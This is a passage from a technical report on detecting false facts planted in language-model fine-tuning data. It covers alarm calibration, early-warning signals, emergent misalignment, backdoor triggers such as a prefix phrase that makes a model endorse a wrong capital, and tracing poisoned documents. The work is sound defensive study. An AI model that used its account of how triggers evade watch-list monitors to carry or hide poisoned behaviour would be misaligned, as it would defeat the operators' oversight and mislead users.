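These figures assume that the operator knows the standard deviation, but a handful of twins gives a poor estimate of it. With five twins, some facts will by chance have moved almost equally in all five, so their thresholds will be much too low. A threshold of 3.9 estimated standard deviations would then give about 12 false alarms per 1,000 facts instead of the intended 0.05. Getting down to 0.05 would require a threshold of about 17, which would miss nearly every change. The same problem affects Parekh's alarm at two standard deviations above the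 clean mean. It should go off in about 2% of clean updates, but if it is set from five clean runs, the expected rate is about 7%.

The operator can fix this by estimating one standard deviation for a group of similar facts from all their falls together, while keeping a separate average for each fact. With five twins, the threshold is then about 4.3, slightly above 3.9 because the averages are still uncertain. This works only if the facts in a group vary by similar amounts.

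### When facts drift together

An update that makes the model favour longer answers could lower hundreds of margins at once. When margins move together, the Bonferroni correction still keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but it is stricter than necessary. If 1,000 facts fell into 50 groups, with the margins in each group moving almost identically, a threshold of 3.1 would be enough, and using 3.9 would miss changes unnecessarily.

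For the whole list, ignoring shared drift has the opposite effect and causes false alarms. Suppose the operator averages the falls of 1,000 facts, each with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The average has a standard deviation of 0.03 if the facts move independently, but 0.32, ten times as much, if every pair has a correlation of 0.1. An operator who assumed independence and set the alarm at three standard deviations would then get an alarm in about 38% of clean updates.

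The whole-list threshold should therefore come from the twins, with each twin counting as one observation. The operator can do the same for individual facts by recording the largest z across all facts in each twin and setting the alarm above the highest of these values. This accounts for shared drift without a formula, but it takes many twins. The chance that a clean update will exceed all n twins is 1/(n + 1), so five twins give a false-alarm rate of 17%, and it takes 19 to reach 5%.

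In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) calibrated alarms in this way for classifiers that score a stream of user prompts. The threshold was the 97th percentile of the largest readings from each of 50 clean streams, which should give false alarms in about 3% of clean streams. When each classifier was tested on 200 clean streams, the rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the threshold on similar traffic. Calibrating on 50 clean streams therefore gave only rough control of the false-alarm rate, and most operators could afford to train far fewer than 50 clean runs.

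An operator needs both kinds of threshold because an average can hide a few large changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested fine-tuned models on seven kinds of behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score did not move, although the models had clearly shifted on two of the seven. The paper also treats the six paraphrases of each question as one statistical unit because their answers are correlated. For the same reason, ten phrasings of one fact should count as one fact.

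### Adding up evidence across checkpoints

A fact can lose ground steadily without any single drop being large enough to set off the alarm. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the drops. At each checkpoint t, the operator calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

where z(t) is the fall since the previous checkpoint, measured against the twins as before, and k is a small allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when S passes a fixed limit.

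If k is 0.5 and the whole-list average falls by 1.5 standard deviations more than normal between each pair of checkpoints, S rises by 1 each time and reaches a limit of 5 at the fifth checkpoint. None of the five readings would be remarkable alone. In a clean update, z averages zero, so the allowance keeps bringing S back towards zero. A limit of 5 suits a single series. Running 1,000 sums, one per fact, requires a higher limit, which the operator can again set from the largest sum in each twin.

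A simpler way to add up the drops is to compare every checkpoint with the old model instead of the previous checkpoint. This works well if the false text is spread through the whole update. CUSUM works better when the false text arrives late, because the comparison with the old model also includes the harmless drift from before it arrived. Neither method helps if the whole change happens between two checkpoints.

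Leong also tried a betting test, which starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that each new reading will be higher than normal. If nothing has changed, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds however often the operator looks, so they can check every checkpoint as it arrives. But the limit requires knowing the normal average exactly, and Leong had to estimate it. Leong found that the test's apparent advantage over the simpler alarm at detecting small changes came from having more reference data.

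### Testing the alarm with planted falsehoods

Clean twins show how often the alarm goes off for no reason, but not whether it detects real changes. To test this, Kaplan starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Kaplan then measures the response to known amounts of harmful data, using models fine-tuned on medical advice with the harmful share varied from none to all of it.

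In the null test for preference margins, the operator scores one checkpoint twice, preferably on different hardware. The readings should agree closely because the operator reads probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. For the doses, the operator could choose 30 harmless facts that the model knows, such as the number of strings on a cello, and plant a false version of each. Ten facts might get 10 false statements each, another ten 50 each, and the last ten 250 each. The planted statements should not reuse the wording of the watch-list questions, or the test will be too easy.

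If the monitor detects nothing at 50 statements and everything at 250 in tests, the absence of an alarm during the real update is little evidence against changes from smaller doses. Even ten detections out of ten would be limited evidence of reliability, because a monitor that detects only 74% of such changes would still detect all ten 5% of the time.

It would be sensible to run the trial with reasoning both on and off, because this setting affected Kaplan's results. One of the models Kaplan tested, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same trained models shifted steadily as the share rose. Kaplan studied behaviour such as self-interest and compliance with harmful requests, so planted facts may not follow the same pattern.

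### Why a high AUROC can make a poor alarm

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases and does not depend on any threshold. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show how little AUROC can reveal about an alarm's performance. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that converts camera images and instructions into robot movements. They covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate on simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe on the model's internal activations to recognise the steps just before a failure, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.972.

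The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of the probe's scores in clean episodes, where nothing covered the image. A warning required two consecutive steps above this threshold and lasted three steps. The probe still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per clean episode.

Most of this follows from the number of readings. Warnings were active for 2.63% of clean steps, which implies that an episode had about 380 steps. By design, 5% of those steps, or about 19 per episode, would exceed the threshold. An operator who applied the same percentile to 1,000 facts at 12 checkpoints would get about 600 readings above the threshold in a clean update.

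The probe's real performance could be better or worse than these numbers. Some of the warnings may have been right, because the robot also failed in 43 of 100 clean episodes. But Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and they set the threshold on the same clean episodes in which they counted warnings. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC dropped to 0.689.

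In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing detectors only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. This comparison is more informative than an ordinary AUROC, but a threshold that was right when the operator set it can still become wrong.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) took probes that detect harmful prompts, set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In another case, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with little change in AUROC. The AUROC depends only on how the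 scores are ranked, and the updates had shifted and stretched all the scores together, which leaves their ranking intact.

Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts on the new model and resetting the threshold. A truth monitor could use its control facts the same way, as part of the checks that every probe needs after fine-tuning. But the operator has to protect this reference set. When Shire and Kim put 10 high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

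### How many alarms are real

If poisoned updates are rare, most alarms will be false, even from a well-calibrated monitor. Suppose 1 update in 1,000 is poisoned, and the monitor detects 90% of poisoned updates and gives a false alarm on 2% of the rest. Over 1,000 updates, it will produce about 20 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about 4% of alarms will be real.

| Share of updates poisoned | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
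|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000, two independent checks | 81% | 0.04% | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 2% | 70% |

It may be acceptable for only about 4% of alarms to indicate a poisoned model. An operator who updates a model every week would get about one false alarm a year. At 4%, investigating an alarm is worthwhile if releasing a poisoned model would cost more than about 23 times as much as the investigation, which seems likely for a hospital. Alarms can also reveal accidental errors, which are probably much more common than attacks and are also worth finding.

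Requiring two checks to agree removes many false alarms, but only if the checks make different mistakes. A preference margin and a truth probe may both react to the same harmless drift, and then the second check removes few false alarms.

It is also hard to prove that a false-alarm rate is as low as 2%. To be 95% confident, an operator would need about 149 clean runs with no alarms. In practice, the operator will estimate the rate from a few twins and an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

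### What monitoring costs

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Scoring 1,000 facts in ten phrasings, with two answers each and 30 tokens per run, comes to 600,000 tokens. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes 2 × 7 billion × 600,000, or 8.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 42 seconds.

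The table compares this with two updates of the same model, one as small as Churina and colleagues' and one of a more realistic size. The lens figures assume hidden states of 4,096 numbers and sequences of 128 tokens.

| Task | Operations | Share of a 12-million-token update | Share of a 10-billion-token update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the list at one checkpoint | 8.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7% | 0.002% |
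| Scoring it at 12 checkpoints | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 20% | 0.024% |
| Fitting a Jacobian lens on 10 sequences | 7.3 × 10¹⁶ | 15% | 0.017% |
| Fitting a Jacobian lens on 1,000 sequences | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | about 15 times the update | 1.7% |
| Training one clean twin | same as the update | 100% | 100% |

Clean twins require by far the most computation. A single full-length twin doubles the computation needed for training, and the 19 needed for a 5% false-alarm rate without a formula would multiply it by 20. For the small update, each twin would take the processor above about 42 minutes, so running 19 is feasible. For the large one, each would take about 580 hours. Shorter twins would need less computation, but the operator would have to guess how drift grows over the rest of the update.

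Reading a truth probe or a logit-lens margin adds almost no compute to scoring. Cunningham and colleagues give the overhead of checking a model's incoming prompts as a share of the compute used to run the model: about 0.1% for a linear probe, 3% for a probe that reads the model's response to an added question, 4.25% for a classifier made by retraining one layer, and about 25% for a separate classifier model. The figures for the linear probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model. CANARY also needs compute to train its sparse autoencoder once.

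Cunningham and colleagues also reduced compute by using a small check to decide which prompts need a larger one. The total compute is the small check's compute plus the larger check's compute multiplied by the share of prompts that reach it. With the best small checks, this reduced compute more than tenfold without making detection significantly worse. The same approach suits activation patching and head ablation, which together take 612 runs per prompt in a model with 36 layers of 16 heads. Testing ten suspicious facts, in one phrasing each, takes 6,120 runs, fewer than the 20,000 in one round of scoring. Testing all 1,000 facts would take 612,000.

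Storage is a smaller expense. A 7-billion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter takes up 14 GB, so 12 checkpoints take up 168 GB. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's running averages, which can add 56 GB per checkpoint. LoRA checkpoints are far smaller because they contain only the added weights. The operator can delete the twins' checkpoints after scoring them and keep only the readings.

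Staff time may cost more than any of the computing except the twins. At five minutes per fact, checking 1,000 true answers and their rivals takes about 83 hours, and a medical list requires staff who can judge whether a wrong dose is plausible. If the operator replaces a tenth of the list for each weekly update to keep attackers from learning it, checking the new facts takes about eight more hours a week.

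## Whether the internal signal comes early enough to warn

Whether an accurate alarm comes early enough depends on what the operator wants to prevent, which could be wrong answers in ordinary tests, the release of a damaged model, or a change that is hard to undo. The evidence that internal readings give early warning is better for traits such as harmfulness than for single facts.

### Three deadlines

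For the first deadline, the lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the first wrong answer that ordinary tests would catch:

lead time = t(wrong) − t(alarm)

If the alarm goes off at step 3,000 and the model first names Marseille as the capital of France at step 7,000, the lead time is 4,000 steps. The lead time is negative if tests detect the error before the alarm goes off.

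The release lead, t(release) − t(alarm), is the easiest lead to get. An operator who scores the last checkpoint before release can act on the result even if the alarm and the first wrong answer occur at the same time. For this purpose, detecting changes that don't show up in the answers matters more than detecting them early.

The repair lead is t(hard) − t(alarm), where t(hard) is the last checkpoint from which a fixed amount of retraining still restores the fact. An operator who kept the old model can always go back to it, so this deadline matters mainly to someone who wants to keep the rest of the update. The deadline also depends on what counts as restoring the fact. Tian and Rizoiu found that retraining models on true statements restored the facts but not decisions that depended on them.

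One experiment could measure all three. Researchers would plant false versions of perhaps 50 well-known facts in an otherwise ordinary update and save checkpoints often. At each checkpoint, they would ask the model about those facts and take internal readings on them. They would use clean twins to set thresholds that give the readings and the answer tests the same low false-alarm rate. They would also retrain a copy of each checkpoint on true statements to find the last one at which retraining still restores each fact.

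The results would have to cover every planted fact, including those that go wrong without an alarm and those that set off the alarm but never go wrong. An average lead time that left these out would make the monitor look better than it is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a similar experiment for harmful behaviour, with matched harmless training runs for comparison, but leaves it as future work.

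### Why a flip is too late

A monitor that alerts only when the preference margin turns negative gives almost no warning, because the margin and the answer come from the same probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable answer, it stops giving the true one as soon as a false one overtakes it. The same applies to the layer margin at the final layer. Any advance warning has to come from a margin that is shrinking but still positive, or from an earlier layer.

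Ordinary tests can sometimes detect even a shrinking margin, because software that samples its answers will sometimes pick the false one. At a margin of 2.2 nats, the false answer has about a tenth of the two answers' combined probability. If the model gives no other answers, a test that samples 20 of them will include at least one false answer 88% of the time, compared with 18% at 4.6 nats. The margin is therefore most useful above about 5 nats, where false answers are too rare to show up in a test of practical size.

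The amount of warning a shrinking margin gives depends on how it shrinks. Suppose a fact starts with a margin of 6.0 nats, and the alarm goes off when the margin has fallen by more than 2.5 nats. That threshold is five standard deviations if normal drift has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The table shows two invented sequences with checkpoints every 1,000 steps.

| Training step | Steady decline | Sudden drop |
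|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 3,000 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 4,000 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 6,000 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 7,000 | −0.3 | −2.0 |

With the steady decline, the alarm goes off at step 3,000 and the answer turns wrong at step 7,000. With the sudden drop, both happen at step 7,000, so the lead time is zero.

More frequent checkpoints help only a little. Suppose readings taken every 100 steps during the sudden drop are 4.6 at step 6,400, 3.2 at 6,500, 1.4 at 6,600 and −0.4 at 6,700. The alarm now goes off at step 6,500, which is 200 steps before the first wrong answer. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would have only about a one in five chance of landing in those 200 steps.

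Whether 200 steps is enough time depends on how many tokens each step processes. In an update as small as Churina and colleagues', the processor assumed in the earlier estimates would train a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps in about 42 seconds. Scoring 1,000 facts once takes as long, so the fact would flip before the operator had the reading unless training paused for each check. With a million tokens per step, the same 200 steps would take almost 12 hours. In the small update, scoring the whole list every 100 steps would also take twice as much compute as the training itself. Scoring a tenth of the list at most checkpoints and all of it occasionally would take less.

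The starting margin matters too. In a steady decline, the lead time is roughly

(M − a) / r

where M is the starting margin, a is the fall that sets off the alarm and r is the decline per step. A fact that starts at 2.0 turns wrong before it has fallen by 2.5, so the alarm gives no warning at all. The facts a model knows least well are therefore the hardest to protect this way.

### How suddenly models change

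Real changes can happen entirely between two checkpoints. In Churina and colleagues' fully poisoned 3B model, the average top-layer margin fell from +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161, the next checkpoint in their layer analysis.

In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained small models to finish ten sentences with a given word instead of a near-synonym, such as "longing" instead of "yearning". After every training step, they scored each model's preference by combining its word probabilities with a measure of how similar the words are. In SmolLM-360M, which has 360 million parameters, the score for "longing" barely moved for eight steps and then jumped at the ninth. The score for "purpose" over "meaning" rose gradually.

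They argue that the gap between the two words' raw scores grows smoothly, by about 0.01 per step, with no sudden change inside the model at such a jump. In their account, the jump appears only when the model converts scores into probabilities. If they are right, the margin would give an operator warning of the jump, because it is a gap in raw scores.

Their numbers don't support this, however. They report that the probability of "longing" jumped from about 0.5 to 0.95 in one step. That takes the word from even odds to 19 to 1 against all other words combined, which requires its raw score to rise by about 2.9 nats relative to the other words. The change they report in the gap at that step, 0.009, could not produce that rise. They calculated the gap after rescaling every word's vector to the same length, so it differs from the gap that determines the model's probabilities. The preference margin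 may have jumped as well. They also report a combined score of +0.95 after the jump, although their formula can't give more than about 0.53 for this pair of words.

When Prakash and Dontabhaktuni updated all of SmolLM's weights, the nine words that the model did not already prefer all overtook their rivals within 11 steps. With LoRA at the same learning rate, seven did so between steps 30 and 50, and two had not done so by step 50. Sharp jumps disappeared under LoRA in SmolLM and GPT-2 medium, but all ten jumps remained in Llama-3.2-1B, and the researchers could not explain why. Operators should probably take readings more often when they update all the weights, but they can't assume that LoRA will make changes gradual.

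Learning a fact for the first time can also look sudden. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a study of models trained on synthetic facts, found that performance stayed level for a while before the models learned precise facts about individuals. Fine-tuning on new individuals then quickly corrupted the models' stored knowledge of the earlier ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that changes in a model's internals and in its behaviour need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. It also warns that tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. Even if a check finds no problem 90% of the way through an update, the final model therefore still needs to be checked.

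### Signs that come before a wrong answer

The model's answers may give an early sign. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. The training loss, which developers usually watch, did not show this.

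A model that is learning a falsehood might therefore answer yes to "Is Marseille the capital of France?" while still answering "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?" If so, asking about the false answer directly would give some early warning without access to the model's internals. But the invented facts had no established answer to replace, so the order might be different for a fact the model has already learned.

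When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to a factual question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. In paired yes-or-no questions, the operator subtracts the score for Marseille from the score for Paris. A model that accepts both would score about zero, so an alarm triggered only by a negative score would miss the change. The operator should also record the score for Marseille separately and compare it with the score for a city that nobody has planted, such as Lyon.

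A margin can shrink close to zero before the model answers a direct question wrongly, but by then the model's answers may already have led to wrong decisions. In Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game, a fixed rule picks one of eight city cards based on the model's yes-or-no answers. After training on 500 false statements per country, many facts still passed the direct test. In the 0.5B model, these facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one, and in the 1.5B model, they accounted for 12 of 18. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way in only 3 games and 1.5 games on average.

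In Churina and colleagues' data, the change appeared at the output first, so earlier layers gave no warning. At step 1,161 of the fully poisoned 3B run, the average margin was −4.8 at the top layer but still slightly positive at layer 24. The margin in the middle layers had turned negative only by the end of training, when it was around −0.5. This is weak evidence because the logit lens is less reliable in the middle layers, where the average margin was close to zero from the start and had little room to fall. A better lens or a truth probe might show a different order.

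Other internal measures have produced mixed results. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to be helpful, harmless or both. They used a method that counts clusters and loops to track the shape of the cloud formed by the hidden states of 750 prompts. The shape changed fastest very early, around step 20 in one model. This was never later than when the model's output probabilities changed fastest, and in several cases it was slightly earlier.

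That lead is small, and it would not make a useful alarm. The early burst looked nearly the same for all three kinds of training, so it showed that training had begun but not what the model was learning. The lead also depends heavily on the output test. The internal change looks hardly early compared with output probabilities but very early compared with refusals, because in three of the four models the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 2–3% throughout.

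Behaviour can also change while an internal reading stays the same. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. The share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the AUROC of a probe for a type of arithmetic error stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. The method was able to detect changes, since it found some near the output.

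### Warnings about harmful traits

The strongest evidence that an internal signal can come before bad behaviour concerns traits. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. They found a feature they call the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

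They then trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. The feature became substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score on 44 test prompts was still 0%. The score rose above zero at 25% for incorrect health advice and at 75% for insecure code.

This lead is measured in the share of bad examples, and each share had its own finished model, so the result does not show how many steps earlier the feature would have risen within a single run. A 5% set contains 300 bad examples, and a run with 25% reaches that number after a fifth of its training. As a rough guess, the feature would have risen by then if only the number of bad examples mattered. But the good examples probably matter too, and only frequent checkpoints would settle the question.

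Parekh's claim that CANARY detects smaller shares of harmful data than output tests do is also about dose. The output test used 30 prompts, and a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time would pass it more than half the time.

The 0% score may also reflect the choice of questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they instructed the model to format its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment appeared even with 5%. Wang and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with secure code. Still, the toxic-persona feature may have been detecting misalignment that was already present but that the standard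 questions failed to bring out. In that case, the feature would still be useful for detecting misalignment, but it would not have given a warning before the behaviour began.

These results provide little evidence about single facts, which affect far fewer prompts than a harmful persona does. Wang and colleagues also found that strengthening the toxic-persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. They chose the feature by studying nine models they already knew were misaligned.

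*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a paper by Fomin, David and LeVi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives reasons for caution even about traits. It tests whether internal readings can predict harmful text or actions before a model produces them. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction in the hidden states perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original (AUROC 1.000). But the reading never crossed its alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe response.

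In Llama-3.1-8B, probes identified the subject of a prompt almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, but was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject were no help on another in five of six combinations.

Fomin and colleagues studied warnings within a single response, while an operator wants warnings during training, but the same mistake is possible in both settings. A reading that perfectly distinguishes an old model from a new one may detect only that the model has been trained, and may be unrelated to the facts the model will get wrong.

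### Falsehoods that appear only in some contexts

A watch list can also miss a falsehood that the model states only under certain conditions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about capitals correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the prompt starts with a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", and from these the model learns to agree with the user. When a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito asks for the capital, the model normally says Lima, but it says Quito if the prompt starts with the phrase. Accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%.

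Preference margins for the plain question could stay normal at every checkpoint of such an update, so the alarm would never go off. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding triggers, includes models that have a broader version of the problem and answer science questions incorrectly only when a trigger is present.

A context can have this effect even if nobody designed it as a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user wrote about being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A false fact might also appear only in certain contexts. If an update contains a false drug dose only in forum posts, the model might give the right dose in a formal question and the wrong one in a chatty reply.

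The operator can partly guard against this by asking about each watched fact in contexts that resemble the update's text in format, subject and typical instructions. Five contexts would take five times as much computing as one, which is still small next to a large update. These questions would not reveal a secret phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion phrases of just two tokens, too many to test. Comparing the old and new weights has a better chance of revealing one.

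### Screening the text before training

An operator who has the training text can get the earliest possible warning by checking it before training begins. A falsehood removed then never affects the model, so screening meets all three deadlines. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study, correcting the misleading posts before training reduced the number of answers asserting arson arrests from 15 of 36 to 3 of 36, compared with 1 of 36 for neutral text.

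Recognising the falsehood is the hard part, and ordinary quality filters are rarely designed to do it. In the bushfire posts, a filter would have had to distinguish facing legal action from being arrested for arson.

Searching the text for sentences to which the old model assigns low probability would help, although it would also turn up genuine news. For a 10-billion-token update, scoring all the text with a 7-billion-parameter model would take one processor about 194 hours, a third of the training time. A 500-million-parameter model would take about 14 hours.

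Even a very good screen would flag a long list of sentences. At 25 tokens per sentence, 10 billion tokens make 400 million sentences. If an attacker planted 1,000 false ones, and the screen caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, about 900 of roughly 401,000 flagged sentences would be false. The operator could instead screen only sentences about watched facts. If there were a million such sentences, including all the planted ones, about 900 of 1,900 flagged sentences would be false, and a few people could check them in a week. But like a watch list, this screen would miss false sentences about facts that aren't being watched.

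Researchers can already use internal features linked to traits to search text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features that caused misaligned behaviour in four open models. They then searched a million web documents for the features' sources and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A similar search for false facts would be harder, because a sentence that names Marseille as France's capital looks much like one that names Paris.

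Screening the training text has an advantage over monitoring when a falsehood depends on context. An operator who tests the finished Peru model has to guess the phrase that makes it say Quito. In the training text, the phrase and the wrong answer appear together, so a search for wrong answers about Peru would find both.

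## After an alarm: telling poison from a correct update, and repairing the model

An alarm shows that the model's preference between two answers has changed, but not that the new answer is false. The update may have corrected an error or replaced an outdated fact. The model may have forgotten the fact without learning another answer. Or the training text may have contained a falsehood, deliberate or accidental. No reading from the model can show which answer is true, so someone has to check a trusted outside source, such as a drug regulator's current label.

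If the new answer is right, the operator corrects the watch list and continues. If it is wrong, the operator needs to know what caused the change, because the best repair depends on the cause.

### What the checks can separate

A specialist may take a day to look up a medical fact, but most of the other checks take minutes, so it makes sense to run them in the meantime.

| Check | If the update taught a new answer | If the model forgot the fact or drifted |
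|---|---|---|
| Ask in new phrasings | Most phrasings favour the same new answer | Answers vary with the phrasing |
| See where the probability went | Mostly to one rival | To many rivals |
| Score the control facts | They hold steady | They may fall too |
| Ask about consequences of the fact | Answers often fit the new answer | Answers are mixed |
| Compare with the clean twin | The twin keeps the old answer, unless its text also contained the new one | The twin's margin falls by a similar amount |
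| Search the training text for the rival answer | Passages state it | Few or none do |

A planted falsehood and a correction would both produce the results in the middle column. The checks mainly distinguish learning from forgetting, and only checking the outside source can show whether what the model learned is true.

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 8B on false facts about famous people, which made the original answers less likely and the false ones more likely. They then tried to make the model unlearn the false text. One crude method made the false answers less likely, but the probability went to other plausible answers instead of back to the original ones. After such a change, the margin between the original answer and the planted one could look better even though the model still didn't know the fact. This is another reason to score several plausible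 rivals.

Asking the model about the consequences of a new claim tests how deeply the change goes. Going by the results of Slocum and colleagues, a failure suggests a shallow change, such as a direct edit to the weights. Passing the test is not evidence that the claim is true.

Like probe readings, these checks need a neutral prompt. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) deals with false statements in the prompt, which can reverse an answer even if the weights are fine.

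### Finding the documents responsible

The simplest method is to search the training text for the subject and the new answer close together, such as a drug's name within twenty words of "80 mg". This finds documents that state the falsehood outright, but it can miss paraphrases and return many harmless passages.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested more flexible searches. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that don't exist, trained nine open models on the articles, and asked those models questions about their content. For each answer, a search method ranked the documents and succeeded if a correct source was among the top ten. The collection also contained decoys on the same topics, with similar wording but without the facts that answered the questions.

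On plain questions, the best text search for each model succeeded 56% of the time on average, and a ranking model the researchers trained for the task reached 77%. On indirect questions, the figures fell to 12% and 18%. An operator responding to an alarm already knows the fact and can ask about it plainly, so the higher figures are more relevant. Searching for the question and answer together also helps. With Llama-3.1-8B and plain questions, one search method succeeded 33% of the time with both, but only 4% with the answer alone.

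Finding one source in the top ten is enough to start an investigation. Removing a falsehood from the data is harder, because the operator has to find every document that states it.

Training-data attribution looks for the examples that influenced a particular answer, using measurements from the model itself. The classic method, influence functions, uses gradients of the weights to estimate how the answer would change if training had left out a given example. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use hidden states instead. They describe each training example by a list of numbers, h, that joins two parts:

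- the hidden state at the last token of the prompt
- the gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how the hidden state would have to change to make that response more likely.

They compute the same list for the model's wrong answer and score each example by the cosine similarity of the two lists:

influence = cos(h_example, h_wrong answer)

To test this, they fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, of which 100 contained related errors, such as giving the symbol for silver as Na instead of Ag. The models repeated the errors on 78% to 87% of test questions. Of the 100 highest-scoring examples, 88% to 98% were false, compared with 28% to 43% for influence functions. But the other 900 examples were general instructions, so few of them can have mentioned silver, and a method that recognised only the subject might have done nearly as well. The test would have been better if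 it had included true statements about silver.

In a related test on harmful examples with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method took about 22 minutes, while influence functions took 20 hours. But it still has to run the model on every training document, which takes at least as long as screening all the text with that model before training. An operator could save most of that time by applying the method only to documents found by a text search.

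Investigators can also search by internal features, retrieving the documents that activate the same features as the suspicious prompt. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with such features built in. Before each feed-forward block, a parity bottleneck reduces the hidden state to 48 active features out of about 33,000, much as a sparse autoencoder would.

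They inserted the trigger "deploy" and the target "confidential" at 1,024 places in the training text and fine-tuned a model with about 200 million parameters on the altered text. The model then produced "confidential" in all 128 tests with the trigger, and in about 5% of tests without it. They mixed 100 of the altered documents with 12,800 clean ones. For each of 120 texts containing the trigger, they retrieved the 100 documents with the most similar features.

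These lists contained more altered documents than lists for texts without the trigger, but Mack and colleagues describe the precision as low. A random list of 100 documents would contain 0.78 altered ones on average. (The paper gives the share of altered documents as 0.078%, but 100 altered documents out of 12,900 is 0.78%.) The built-in features did about as well as those from sparse autoencoders, which the researchers had to train separately for every layer.

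This is not yet a practical way to trace false facts. The experiment used a single pair of words, and an operator who knew both could have found every altered document with a text search. An operator also can't add the bottleneck to a finished model without retraining it. Mack and colleagues estimate that training such a model at 1.3 billion parameters costs 8 to 14 times as much as training an ordinary one of similar ability.

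### When no document contains the false answer

Someone with access to a model's weights can change a fact it has learned without using any training text. Knowledge-editing methods such as ROME change one weight matrix so that the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Marseille". A hospital that downloads a model or buys one from a contractor could receive an edited one.

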